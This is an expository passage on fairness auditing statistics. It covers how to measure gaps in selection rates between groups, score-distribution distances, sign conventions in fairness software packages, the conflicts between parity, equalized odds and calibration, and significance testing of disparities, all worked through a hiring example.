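Averaging the gaps between pairs of groups can hide a large gap that affects one group. If one of eight groups is 40 points behind and the other seven have equal rates, that group appears in only 7 of the 28 pairs, and the average gap is 10 points. Weighting by size can make this much worse for small groups. In the example, selecting nobody from a group of 10 among 1,000 applicants would add only about 0.4 points to the weighted average. *Demographic Parity Constrained Minimax Optimal Regression under Linear Model*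 (2022) objects to a weighted measure for this reason and uses the largest distance between any two groups instead. The largest gap seems a better headline figure to publish than the average, as long as the auditor names the two groups that produced it and prints the counts for all the others.

### Systems that produce scores

Many systems give each person a score and leave the decision to someone else, who may change the cut-off over time. Suppose a program scores four women and four men from 0 to 100. The table lists the women and the men separately, each from best to worst.

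| Rank within sex | Woman's score | Man's score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 80 | 15 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The simplest method is to apply the employer's actual cut-off and calculate the gap as before. If everyone who scores at least 70 gets an interview, two of the four men and none of the women get one, so the women's interview rate is 50 percentage points lower than the men's. With a cut-off of 40, three men and all four women get one, so the women's rate is 25 percentage points higher.

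If there is no fixed cut-off, the auditor can compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole pool, which is the method in New York City's bias audit rules. The median here is 55, halfway between the fourth and fifth of the eight scores. Two women and two men score above it, so the gap is zero, compared with 50 percentage points at a cut-off of 70. Using the median amounts to assuming that the employer selects half of the applicants, and few employers interview that many.

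Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, tested how often using the median score instead of the real cut-off changes which groups fall below an impact ratio of 0.8. The researchers, who work at the company Holistic AI, obtained scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment firm that had trained ten models and selected everyone who scored above 50 out of 100. They compared the two methods for each model by gender and by ethnic group, which made 20 comparisons. The methods agreed in 16 of them. In three, a group fell below 0.8 at the real cut-off but not at the median. For one model, for example, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the real cut-off. In the remaining comparison, Asian candidates had a ratio of 0.799 at the median but 0.91 at the real cut-off.

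Some of these disagreements are very narrow. In one of the three, Black candidates' ratio was 0.8005 at the median and 0.786 at the cut-off, which matters only because the threshold lies between the two values. Still, the median was misleading in both directions, and nobody could have known which way without checking the actual cut-off. Filippi and colleagues accept that it is better to use the cut-off when it is known.

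When the cut-off is unknown or keeps changing, the auditor can compare the whole distributions of scores. Let $F_w(x)$ be the share of women who score $x$ or less, and $F_m(x)$ the same share for men. Plotting these shares against the score gives two cumulative curves, which rise from 0 to 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between them:

$$\max_x \left|F_w(x) - F_m(x)\right|$$

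In the example, all four women but only two men score 65 or less, so the distance is 0.5. This equals the largest group disparity that any cut-off could produce, and a cut-off of 70 produces it.

Another option is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance between the scores of people with the same rank in each group. The highest-scoring woman and man are 15 points apart, the next two are 10 apart, and so on, giving an average of (15 + 10 + 5 + 20)/4 = 12.5. If the groups have different sizes, the auditor matches percentiles instead of individuals, for example by comparing the median woman with the median man.

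The Wasserstein distance has a second meaning that makes it easier to explain. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, measured the area between the two cumulative curves, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\int_0^1 \left|F_w(x) - F_m(x)\right| dx$$

The vertical distance between the curves at each cut-off is the group disparity, so the area between them is the average group disparity over all cut-offs. This area also equals the Wasserstein distance. If the employer in the example chose a cut-off at random between 0 and 100, the expected group disparity would be 12.5 percentage points. Han and colleagues argue for this kind of measure because cut-offs change. A college that receives more applications one year has to raise its cut-off, and the group disparity calculated at last year's cut-off may no longer apply.

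The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap, which may occur at a cut-off that nobody would use. The Wasserstein distance gives every cut-off equal weight, including those that would select almost everybody or almost nobody. It also depends on the scale. If the vendor halved all the scores, it would fall from 12.5 to 6.25, although the ranking of applicants and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would stay the same. *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) proves limits on how much the two measures can differ and describes them as rather similar. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the Wasserstein distance here is 0.125 and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.5, so an auditor should not substitute one for the other.

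Filippi and colleagues propose two alternatives based on ratios. They calculate the impact ratio for every possible share of candidates selected, then take either the average ratio or the percentage of those shares at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For one of the ten models, the ratio for Black candidates reached 0.8 at only 33% of the possible selection shares. With either measure, an auditor can give more weight to likely selection shares. That seems the most sensible approach for an employer who always interviews between 5% and 20% of applicants, because the gap among the lowest-scoring candidates then doesn't affect who gets an interview.

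Neither distance shows which group is worse off, and the example has no single answer because men have the two highest scores and also the lowest. The kind of plot used in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) can show this. It puts one group's scores on the horizontal axis and the other group's matching scores on the vertical axis. If the distributions are identical, the points lie on the diagonal. With women on the horizontal axis, the points for the top two ranks would lie above the diagonal and the points for the bottom two below it.

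Comparing average scores is the least reliable shortcut. The women and the men in the example both average 53.75, because the men's higher scores at the top offset their lower scores at the bottom. In an example from Han and colleagues, four people in one group score 0.4 and one scores 0.9, while everybody in the other group scores 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but a cut-off of 0.5 selects one person in five from the first group and everyone from the second.

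A developer can also produce this result by accident. Han and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict who had a job, then retrained it with a penalty on the difference between men's and women's average scores. That difference fell by 94%, from 6.73 percentage points to 0.39. The average gap over all cut-offs, which the penalty did not target directly, fell by only 54%, from 7.12 points to 3.30. An auditor should therefore be wary of a vendor who reports only the measure that the model was trained to reduce.

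With several groups, analysts must again choose between reporting each pair, the maximum or the average. Han and colleagues average over all pairs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists the pairs separately for a model that predicts income. The Wasserstein distances include 0.256 between Asian people and people recorded as "Other", 0.209 between white people and "Other", and 0.143 between Black people and "Other". The separate distances show that the "Other" group is far from all three, which neither the maximum nor the average would show.

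### Names and signs in common software

Free software can do most of these calculations, but it can use the same name for different quantities or give the same quantity opposite signs. Two widely used Python packages are Fairlearn, which began as a Microsoft Research project, and AIF360, which IBM researchers created. As of June 2026, the latest versions were Fairlearn 0.14.0, released that month, and AIF360 0.6.1, released in April 2024, according to Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*.

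Fairlearn calls the gap the demographic parity difference and subtracts the lowest group rate from the highest, so the result is never negative. Its ratio divides the lowest rate by the highest, so it never exceeds 1. In the running example, the difference is 0.15 and the ratio is 0.67. Neither result shows which group is worse off, so the user has to print each group's rate to find out.

AIF360 calculates the gap, which it calls the statistical parity difference, as the unprivileged group's rate minus the privileged group's. If the user marks men as privileged, the result is −0.15. The default treats the group coded as 1 as privileged, so a user who has coded women as 1 and forgets to change the setting will get +0.15. The package's ratio, `disparate_impact`, divides the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's, so the same mistake would change it from 0.67 to 1.5.

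IBM also sells governance software with a measure named statistical parity difference, but with the opposite sign. According to IBM's *Statistical parity difference evaluation metric* (2025), a value below 0 means that the monitored group, usually the protected one, gets more favourable outcomes, so the running example would be +0.15. The same page gives the range as 0 to 1, which is inconsistent with its explanation of negative values.

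| Software | Name | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Demographic parity difference | 0.15 |
| Fairlearn | Demographic parity ratio | 0.67 |
| AIF360 | Statistical parity difference | −0.15 |
| AIF360 | Disparate impact | 0.67 |
| IBM governance software | Statistical parity difference | 0.15 |

Other packages use different terms. AWS calls the difference DPPL, short for "difference in positive proportions in predicted labels", and uses "disparate impact" for the ratio. Lightning AI's *Group Fairness*, which documents the TorchMetrics library, uses "demographic parity" for a ratio, so a perfect score is 1, not 0. Someone who expected a difference could mistake a score of 0.98, which is close to parity, for a very large disparity.

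Two Fairlearn settings can change the result. One compares each group with the overall rate instead of with another group. In the running example, women are 9 points below the overall rate of 39% and men are 6 points above it, so the function returns 0.09 instead of 0.15. The gap is smaller because the overall rate includes the women. This setting does not reproduce Datta and colleagues' comparison of the protected group with everyone else either. To make that comparison in a pool with several groups, the user can recode each person as in or out of the protected group and run the ordinary function on those two groups.

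A user can also get the wrong measure by supplying the wrong input column. AIF360's function accepts both the true outcomes and the system's decisions. If the user supplies only the true outcomes, it returns the difference in base rates, which are the shares of each group that truly have the quality the system tries to predict. This difference describes the applicants, not the program. Fairlearn's function also requires the true outcomes but ignores them when it calculates selection rates. It works only for yes-or-no decisions, as Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* explains, so anyone with scores has to apply a cut-off first or calculate one of the distances separately. Before using any of these packages on real records, an auditor can enter the 1,000 decisions from the running example and check that the output is 15 points with the expected sign.

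## How group disparity relates to statistical parity and other fairness measures

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, is the condition that all groups have the same selection rate. Group disparity measures how far a system is from that condition. The screening program in the running example is 15 points from parity. Whether a system should have equal selection rates is a separate question. Other fairness measures use information that group disparity leaves out. When one group has a larger share of qualified people than another, a system usually cannot satisfy all of these measures at once.

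### Parity as a distance of zero

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, defined statistical parity for systems with any number of possible outcomes. Their definition compares how the outcomes are distributed in two groups. If $P(a)$ is the share of one group that receives outcome $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the share of the other group, the total variation distance between the two distributions is:

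$$D_{tv}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|P(a) - Q(a)\right|$$

A system satisfies statistical parity "up to bias ε" if this distance is at most ε. Parity is exact when ε is zero.

A yes-or-no decision has only two outcomes. Let $r_w$ and $r_m$ be the selection rates for women and men. Their rejection rates are $1-r_w$ and $1-r_m$, which differ by the same amount as the selection rates, so:

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\left|r_w - r_m\right| + \left|(1-r_w)-(1-r_m)\right|\Big) = \left|r_w - r_m\right|$$

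The right-hand side is group disparity. In the running example, the sum is ½(0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, so the program satisfies parity up to a bias of 0.15 but not up to 0.14.

When a decision has more than two possible outcomes, a single gap between groups is not enough to establish parity. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) gives the example of a lender with three loan tiers, where parity requires equal rates in every tier. Suppose an employer offers some applicants an in-person interview and others a video interview. If 10% of women and 35% of men get the in-person interview, and 35% of women and 10% of men get the video interview, then 45% of each sex gets an interview and the gap in overall interview rates is zero. The total variation distance is 0.25, because it equals the largest gap an auditor could find by counting any outcome or combination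 of outcomes as favourable.

Under exact parity, knowing that the program selected someone gives no information about that person's sex. In the running example, women are 40% of the applicants but only 31% of the people selected, and under exact parity they would be 40% of both. Approximate parity doesn't guarantee a similar result in general, although Dwork and colleagues state that the two groups' shares of the people selected differ by at most ε. If a program selects 1% of one group and 2% of another group of the same size, ε is 0.01, but two thirds of the people selected come from the second group.

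### Comparison with the whole pool

Some definitions compare a group with everyone, including its own members. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, define parity this way. As a condition it is equivalent, since a group's rate equals the overall rate exactly when it equals everyone else's. As a measure it gives smaller numbers. Let $q$ be the group's share of the pool, $r_g$ its selection rate and $r_o$ the rate for everyone else. The overall rate is $r = q\,r_g + (1-q)\,r_o$, and subtracting it from the group's rate gives:

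$$r_g - r = (1-q)(r_g - r_o)$$

Fairlearn's option to compare with the overall rate therefore reduces the 15-point gap to 9 points, because women are 40% of the pool and the gap is multiplied by 0.6. For a group that is 90% of the pool, a 15-point gap would shrink to 1.5 points. An employer with mostly female applicants could make a large gap look small by comparing women with the overall rate.

Papers name these comparisons inconsistently, so the name alone doesn't tell readers which one a paper uses. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) lists both comparisons among published definitions and notes that some papers call the comparison with the whole population "statistical parity" while others call it "disparate treatment". In law, disparate treatment means intentional discrimination, which neither formula measures.

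The signed difference is also closely related to covariance, a standard measure of how two quantities vary together. Let $D$ be 1 for people the program selects and 0 for the rest, and let $A$ be 1 for members of the group and 0 for others. The average of $D \times A$ is the share of the pool that is both in the group and selected, $q\,r_g$. Covariance is this average minus the product of the two separate averages:

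$$\text{Cov}(D,A) = q\,r_g - q\,r = q(1-q)(r_g - r_o)$$

For women, this is 0.12 − 0.4 × 0.39 = −0.036, which equals 0.4 × 0.6 × (−0.15). Datta and colleagues describe group disparity as an association between decisions and group membership. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, this equation gives the exact relationship. The factor $q(1-q)$ is very small for small groups. If women were 1% of applicants, the same 15-point gap would give a covariance of only about −0.0015. A developer who trains a model to keep covariance below a fixed limit therefore allows much larger gaps for small groups than for large ones.

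### Base rates and errors

None of these formulas uses any information about whether the decisions were correct. Suppose the employer could find out which applicants would do the job well, and call those applicants qualified. A group's base rate is the share of its members who are qualified. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the program selects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it selects. Everyone the program selects is either qualified or not, so:

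$$\text{selection rate} = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})$$

The table applies this to the 600 men and to three possibilities for the 400 women.

| | Base rate | Qualified people selected | Unqualified people selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 240 of 300 (80%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 45% |
| Women, if 120 are qualified | 30% | 96 of 120 (80%) | 28 of 280 (10%) | 31% |
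| Women, if 160 are qualified | 40% | 96 of 160 (60%) | 24 of 240 (10%) | 30% |
| Women, if 200 are qualified | 50% | 100 of 200 (50%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 30% |

If 120 women are qualified, the gap in selection rates is 14 points even though the program is equally accurate for both sexes. If 200 are qualified, the gap is 15 points and comes entirely from errors, because the program misses half of the qualified women but only a fifth of the qualified men. An auditor who has only the selection rates cannot tell which is the case.

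When both groups have the same error rates, the gap is the difference in base rates multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Here that is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.14. Better predictions make the gap larger. A program that made no errors would select 50% of men and 30% of women, a gap of 20 points. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) notes that a perfect predictor's impact ratio equals the ratio of the base rates, which here is 0.6, well below four-fifths. A lottery would select both groups at the same rate, so a shrinking disparity can mean that a program has become fairer or that it has become less accurate.

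In many cases base rates and errors both contribute. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, split the difference between groups' scores into these parts. For yes-or-no decisions, with $b$ for the base rate, $t$ for the true positive rate and $f$ for the false positive rate, their equation becomes:

$$r_m - r_w = b_m(t_m - t_w) + (1-b_m)(f_m - f_w) + (b_m - b_w)(t_w - f_w)$$

If 160 women are qualified, the terms are 10, 0 and 5 points. So 10 points of the gap come from the program missing qualified women more often than qualified men, and 5 come from the difference in base rates. The equation weights the errors by the men's base rate. Weighting them by the women's base rate is just as valid and gives 8 and 7 points instead, so an auditor who reports such a split should say which weights it uses.

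### Equalized odds and calibration

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds, a condition that ignores differences in base rates. It requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates, so that qualified people have the same chance in every group. In the table, the program meets both conditions if 120 women are qualified and neither if 160 or 200 are.

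A program that makes no errors always satisfies equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues considered a major advantage over parity. The condition also penalises a model that is accurate only for the majority. However, checking it requires knowing who was actually qualified, and like parity, it doesn't depend on how the program reached its decisions. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations with different causes, which people might judge differently, can produce identical statistics on decisions, outcomes and groups. No measure based only on those statistics can distinguish them.

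Calibration requires predicted probabilities to match actual rates within each group. For example, of the people in each group given a 70% chance of having some quality, about 70% should have it. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a failure of calibration in COMPAS, software that US courts use to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, so a judge who treated equal scores equally would be too harsh on women.

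For a yes-or-no decision, the positive predictive value is the share of selected people who are qualified. Predictive parity requires this share to be equal across groups. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines a stricter condition, sufficiency, which also requires the share of rejected people who are qualified to be equal across groups.

Calibration is a weak safeguard by itself. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If people of different races within each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still use the scores to deny loans to creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk neighbourhoods.

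### What unequal base rates rule out

The conflict between these measures became a public dispute in 2016. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS had labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate regardless of race. Both sets of figures were correct because they used different measures of fairness.

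The hiring table shows why the two measures could not both be equal for men and women. If 120 women are qualified, the program's error rates are the same for both sexes, but 240 of the 270 selected men are qualified (89%), compared with 96 of the 124 selected women (77%). To reach 89% for women while still selecting 96 qualified ones, the program could select only 12 unqualified women instead of 28. The false positive rate would then be 4% for women and 10% for men. Chouldechova proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that if base rates differ, an imperfect instrument with equal predictive values must have unequal false positive or false negative rates. Changing the threshold does not help either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates the error rates for a calibrated score with base rates of 50% and 30%, and the gap remains at every threshold.

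*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves the equivalent result for scores. It considers three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the predicted quality, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. All three can hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the data allow perfect prediction.

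Selection rates add further conflicts. Matsui Smola and Smola cover every pair of conditions for scores, and with unequal base rates very little is left:

| Conditions required together | Scores that satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates and equal error rates, at every cut-off | Only scores unrelated to the outcome |
| Equal error rates and sufficiency | Only perfect predictions |
| Equal selection rates and sufficiency | None |

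*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates the top row with an invented bank. Among past mortgage customers, 33% of 6,000 experienced workers and 10% of 2,000 young workers repaid on time. The bank's model selects 30% of each group, and its true and false positive rates are also 30% in each group. It therefore satisfies statistical parity and equalized odds, but it selects people who will repay at the same rate as people who won't, which is no better than choosing at random.

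The bottom row depends on requiring sufficiency, and predictive parity alone is easier to combine with equal selection rates. Suppose the employer selects 30% of each sex, or 120 women and 180 men, and 80% of the selected people in both groups are qualified. This is possible with base rates of 30% for women and 50% for men, but 37% of the rejected men would be qualified, compared with 9% of the rejected women. Equal success rates among the people an employer hires are therefore little evidence of how it treated the people it rejected.

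These proofs concern exact equality, and the practical conflict depends on how far apart the base rates are. With base rates of 30% and 32%, an errorless program would have a gap of only 2 points. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study of 18 real datasets that found many models approximately satisfying several conflicting measures. This is consistent with another result: Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that close approximations are possible only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Whether a model counts as approximately fair depends on the tolerance chosen, so the claim is hard to interpret unless the tolerance is stated.

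Matsui Smola and Smola conclude more broadly that passing a finite checklist of fairness criteria never certifies that a system is fair. They prove that if two groups' data differ at all, the groups will differ on some criterion outside the checklist. But they let a criterion compare almost any function of the data, such as how far applicants live from the office, even if the program does not use it. The theorem therefore shows that passing a checklist cannot prove that two groups' data are alike, which is useful to know, but it does not show that the system treats anyone unfairly.

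### Equal rates achieved unfairly

A decision-maker can reach equal selection rates unfairly without using a lottery, and Dwork and colleagues give three examples. In the first, talented members of a minority tend to study engineering while talented members of the majority tend to study finance. An organisation that looks for finance graduates in both groups can select equal shares of each and still miss the minority's best candidates. In the second, a firm picks unqualified members of a group so that their failure will justify rejecting the group later. In the third, an advertiser shows a product to members of a minority who are likely to want it and to members of the majority who are not. The two groups see the advertisement at equal rates, but a click then strongly suggests that a person belongs to the minority.

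The second pattern can arise without malice. Suppose the employer in the running example interviews 39% of each sex, or 156 women and 234 men. It has a good model for men but picks women at random. If 120 of the 400 women who applied are qualified, it can expect to interview about 47 qualified women and 109 unqualified ones. Group disparity would be zero, but the women would seem to do badly at interview. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen when a developer has little or no training data on one group.

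Dwork and colleagues' alternative is individual fairness, the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. It needs a distance $d(x,y)$ between 0 and 1 for every two people $x$ and $y$, showing how different they are for the purpose of the decision. The system can decide at random, with different probabilities for different people, and the distributions of outcomes $M(x)$ and $M(y)$ that it gives two people must satisfy:

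$$D_{tv}\big(M(x), M(y)\big) \le d(x,y)$$

For a yes-or-no decision, the chances of an interview for two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may differ by at most 10 percentage points. An ordinary cut-off can break this rule. With a cut-off of 70, applicants who score 69 and 70 have chances of 0% and 100%, although they are almost alike. Satisfying the rule usually means making chances rise gradually with the score.

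Individual fairness also limits group disparity. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest gap an individually fair system can produce equals the Wasserstein distance between the groups, calculated from $d(x,y)$ instead of from scores. If that distance is 0.15, an individually fair system can produce a gap of up to 15 percentage points. When the distance is close to zero, individual fairness nearly guarantees statistical parity.

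Individual fairness guarantees very little parity if the groups are far apart. In another example from the paper, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. A lender shows a good offer to people with high scores and a worse one to people with low scores. This is individually fair if the distance between people reflects their credit scores, but the shares of the two groups that see the good offer differ by 80 percentage points. A lender that wanted to avoid the minority could replace the worse offer with a hostile message and drive away 90% of the minority while losing only 10% of other customers. For such cases, Dwork and colleagues suggest requiring parity between the groups and individual fairness within each. They call parity inadequate as a general definition of fairness, but they don't reject it as a goal.

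Individual fairness is difficult to apply because it requires a measure of the distance between people, such as an applicant with a degree and a two-year career break and one with no degree and ten years' experience. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the distance one of the hardest parts of their approach, and expect society to settle for its best approximation. They suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could propose it, and want it to be public and open to revision. Comparing people across groups is the hardest part, because similar records may reflect different opportunities. Choosing a distance therefore still involves arguing about which differences should count.

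### The dispute over equal rates

The strength of the case for requiring equal selection rates depends on how accurate the data are. Employers, courts and banks seldom observe the trait they care about, so they use a substitute, such as a supervisor's rating, an arrest or a repayment record. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of a group whose members are more likely to be arrested for the same crime. Recorded reoffending would be higher for that group even if true reoffending were equal, and a model trained on the records would probably learn the difference.

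Biased records can make equalized odds look satisfied when it isn't. Suppose that half of the women in the hiring table are qualified, like half of the men, but supervisors rate only 120 of the 200 qualified women as qualified, so the women's recorded base rate is 30%. The program selects 80% of those 120 women and 10% of the other 280, the same rates as for men, so an auditor who relies on the ratings finds equal error rates. But if the program also selects 10% of the 80 overlooked women, it picks 104 of the 200 qualified women, or 52%, compared with 80% of qualified men. In this case, the 14-point gap in selection rates is a better warning of the disparity than equalized odds calculated from the ratings.

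Adjusting the records until they show parity may not remove the disparity between groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) summarises 2026 work in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to give the groups equal base rates. The groups then appeared to be at parity on standard measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from an audit study.

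Even accurate records can reflect injustice. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish between the potential people are born with, the abilities they develop and the measurements an employer sees. Unequal schools can give two people with equal potential different abilities before any employer measures them. Hertweck and colleagues found two counterexamples to the rule that parity is right if and only if group differences come from injustice or bad measurement, so showing that a difference is unjust doesn't settle whether selection rates should be equal. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) adds that the remedy must not harm the disadvantaged group. A bank that approves more loans to people who cannot repay them may leave those people with fees and a worse credit record.

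Corbett-Davies and Goel, the best-known critics of equal rates, consider a judge who must decide whom to detain before trial. If preventing a violent crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, detention is worthwhile when the risk is at least 50%, whatever the person's race. When a larger share of one group is above 50%, that group's detention rate will be higher. Equalising the rates requires different thresholds, perhaps 40% for one group and 60% for the other, and the judge would then detain or release a person with a 45% risk depending on their race.

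They also argue that group rates depend too much on people whose scores are far from the threshold. If another 100 women with very low scores applied for the job in the running example, the women's selection rate would fall from 30% to 24% and the gap would grow from 15 to 21 percentage points, even though the program would treat every existing applicant as before.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) add the example of diabetes screening in an expanded version of the paper. A blood test is available to everyone, but it takes time and carries some risk, so people who are sure they don't have the disease would rather not take it. If the groups differ in risk, equal screening rates mean testing low-risk people in one group who would be better off without the test, or missing high-risk people in the other, and neither benefits anyone. They also report a more striking result, that popular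 definitions of fairness could give a college a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared. This is weaker evidence against equal rates, because they discuss admissions in connection with causal definitions instead.

The diabetes example is convincing, but it doesn't carry over easily to jobs. Almost every applicant wants an interview, and there aren't enough for everyone, so a higher rate for one group can mean a lower rate for another. Corbett-Davies and colleagues draw this distinction themselves, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that wider effects on society might justify different thresholds in lending or education. The argument for a single threshold also depends on accurate estimates of risk. If those estimates came from the biased supervisors' ratings above, a single threshold would hold qualified women to a higher standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel admit that this problem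 has no easy solution, but they suggest predicting outcomes that are less open to bias, such as arrests for violent crime instead of minor offences.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to assume the data are accurate when nobody can check. Friedler and colleagues argue in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) that forcing equal rates is unfair to individuals if the data accurately reflect their qualities, but that treating people according to the data discriminates if the groups are really equal and the data distort this. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) concludes that individual and group fairness don't conflict in themselves, since an advocate of either could make either assumption. That seems right, although it doesn't help an auditor decide which assumption fits a particular employer.

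Bargh and colleagues, who work for the Dutch justice ministry, recommend examining base rates before relying on statistical parity. This advice is sensible but hard to follow. As they note, legal and professional frameworks adopted parity partly because it needs no outcome data, and without such data nobody knows the base rates. Employers, for example, see the job performance only of people they hire. The employer in the running example could learn more by also interviewing a random sample of the 610 people its program rejected. If the interviewers found equally small shares of the rejected women and men suitable, that would be evidence against the idea that the program was overlooking good women, provided that the interviewers were not biased in the same way.

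The choice of measure also depends on which mistake does the most harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads. A first-stage hiring program is closest to the screening test, since its worst mistake is to reject a good candidate before a person has considered them. Equal opportunity would therefore be the better standard for it if trustworthy outcome data were available. The gap in selection rates is still worth measuring when that data is missing, because an employer can investigate a 15-point gap without assuming that the right gap is zero.

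## Errors from small samples and missing group records

The calculations so far assume that each selection rate is exact and that the auditor knows which applicants are women and which are men. In real audits, both assumptions often fail. A gap can arise by chance, because a different set of applicants would have given different rates, and many organisations keep no record of people's race or sex. Collecting more decisions reduces the error from chance but doesn't remove the error from guessing people's groups, which can be much larger.

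### Testing the 15-point gap

In the running example, the employer has the records of all 1,000 applicants, so the 15-point gap is exact for those people. Chance matters when the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about the program in general, such as whether it would also select fewer women from next year's applicants. The 1,000 people are then a sample of those who might have applied.

The usual check is the two-proportion z-test. It starts by supposing that the program selects women and men at the same underlying rate, for which the best estimate is the overall rate, $r$ = 39%. It then compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance alone would typically produce:

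$$z = \frac{r_m - r_w}{\sqrt{r(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{n_w}+\frac{1}{n_m}\right)}} = \frac{0.15}{0.0315} \approx 4.8$$

Here $n_w$ and $n_m$ are the numbers of women and men. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance gap, which is about 3 points for groups of 400 and 600. If the underlying rates were equal, a gap of 15 points or more in either direction would occur about twice in a million samples. This probability is called the p-value. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a z above 1.96.

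A 95% confidence interval shows which underlying gaps are compatible with the data. It no longer supposes that the rates are equal, so it uses each group's own rate:

$$(r_m - r_w) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r_w(1-r_w)}{n_w}+\frac{r_m(1-r_m)}{n_m}} = 0.15 \pm 0.06$$

The interval runs from 9 to 21 points. If auditors repeated the exercise with many new sets of applicants, about 95% of their intervals would contain the underlying gap. A similar calculation on the logarithm of the impact ratio gives an interval from 0.56 to 0.79 for the ratio itself, so the data narrowly support a ratio below four-fifths.

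Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that this kind of interval is valid in large samples for the signed difference between a group and everyone else. Their variance formula simplifies to the one above.

These formulas assume that records are independent, so they give intervals that are too narrow if the same people appear several times. In one comparison of error rates in *Same Model, Different People* (2026), for example, the 43 hospital visits in one group came from 38 patients, and the 31 visits in the other came from 24.

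### Why size and significance are separate questions

| Selected in each group | Difference | Impact ratio | z | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 and 12 of 30 | 10 points | 0.75 | 0.7 | −17 to 37 points |
| 120 of 400 and 270 of 600 | 15 points | 0.67 | 4.8 | 9 to 21 points |
| 9,600 of 20,000 and 10,000 of 20,000 | 2 points | 0.96 | 4.0 | 1 to 3 points |

The smallest sample has a ratio below four-fifths, but the protected group's underlying rate could be anywhere from 37 points lower to 17 points higher than the comparison group's. In the largest sample the ratio is close to 1, yet chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The z value measures the strength of the evidence that some gap exists. If the rates stay the same, z grows with the square root of the sample size, so 100 times as many applicants would raise the first row's z from 0.7 to 7.2.

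Ferrara and colleagues want to replace fixed thresholds with tests of statistical significance. They randomly split data on criminal defendants 20 times and measured the disparity for a small group each time. A fixed limit of 10 points flagged the group in about half the splits, while their test gave the same answer in all of them. This is a good reason to take sample size into account. But they also define any statistically significant gap as a violation of parity, which makes the 2-point gap in the table a violation but not the 10-point gap, so an auditor still has to decide how large a gap matters.

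*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes combining the two questions by testing whether the gap exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance. A simple version of the test subtracts the tolerance from the gap before dividing by the standard error. With a tolerance of 5 points, the running example gives a z of 3.3, which is strong evidence that the gap exceeds 5 points. With a tolerance of 10 points, z is 1.63, just short of the 1.645 that a one-sided test requires.

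A result that isn't significant does not show that the rates are equal, a point *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes about New York City's law on hiring audits. If a vendor tests 50 applicants and reports "no significant disparity", the test may have had too little data to detect one. To support a claim of near-parity, the whole confidence interval for the difference in rates should lie within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, the interval of 1 to 3 points meets this standard, but the interval of −17 to 37 does not.

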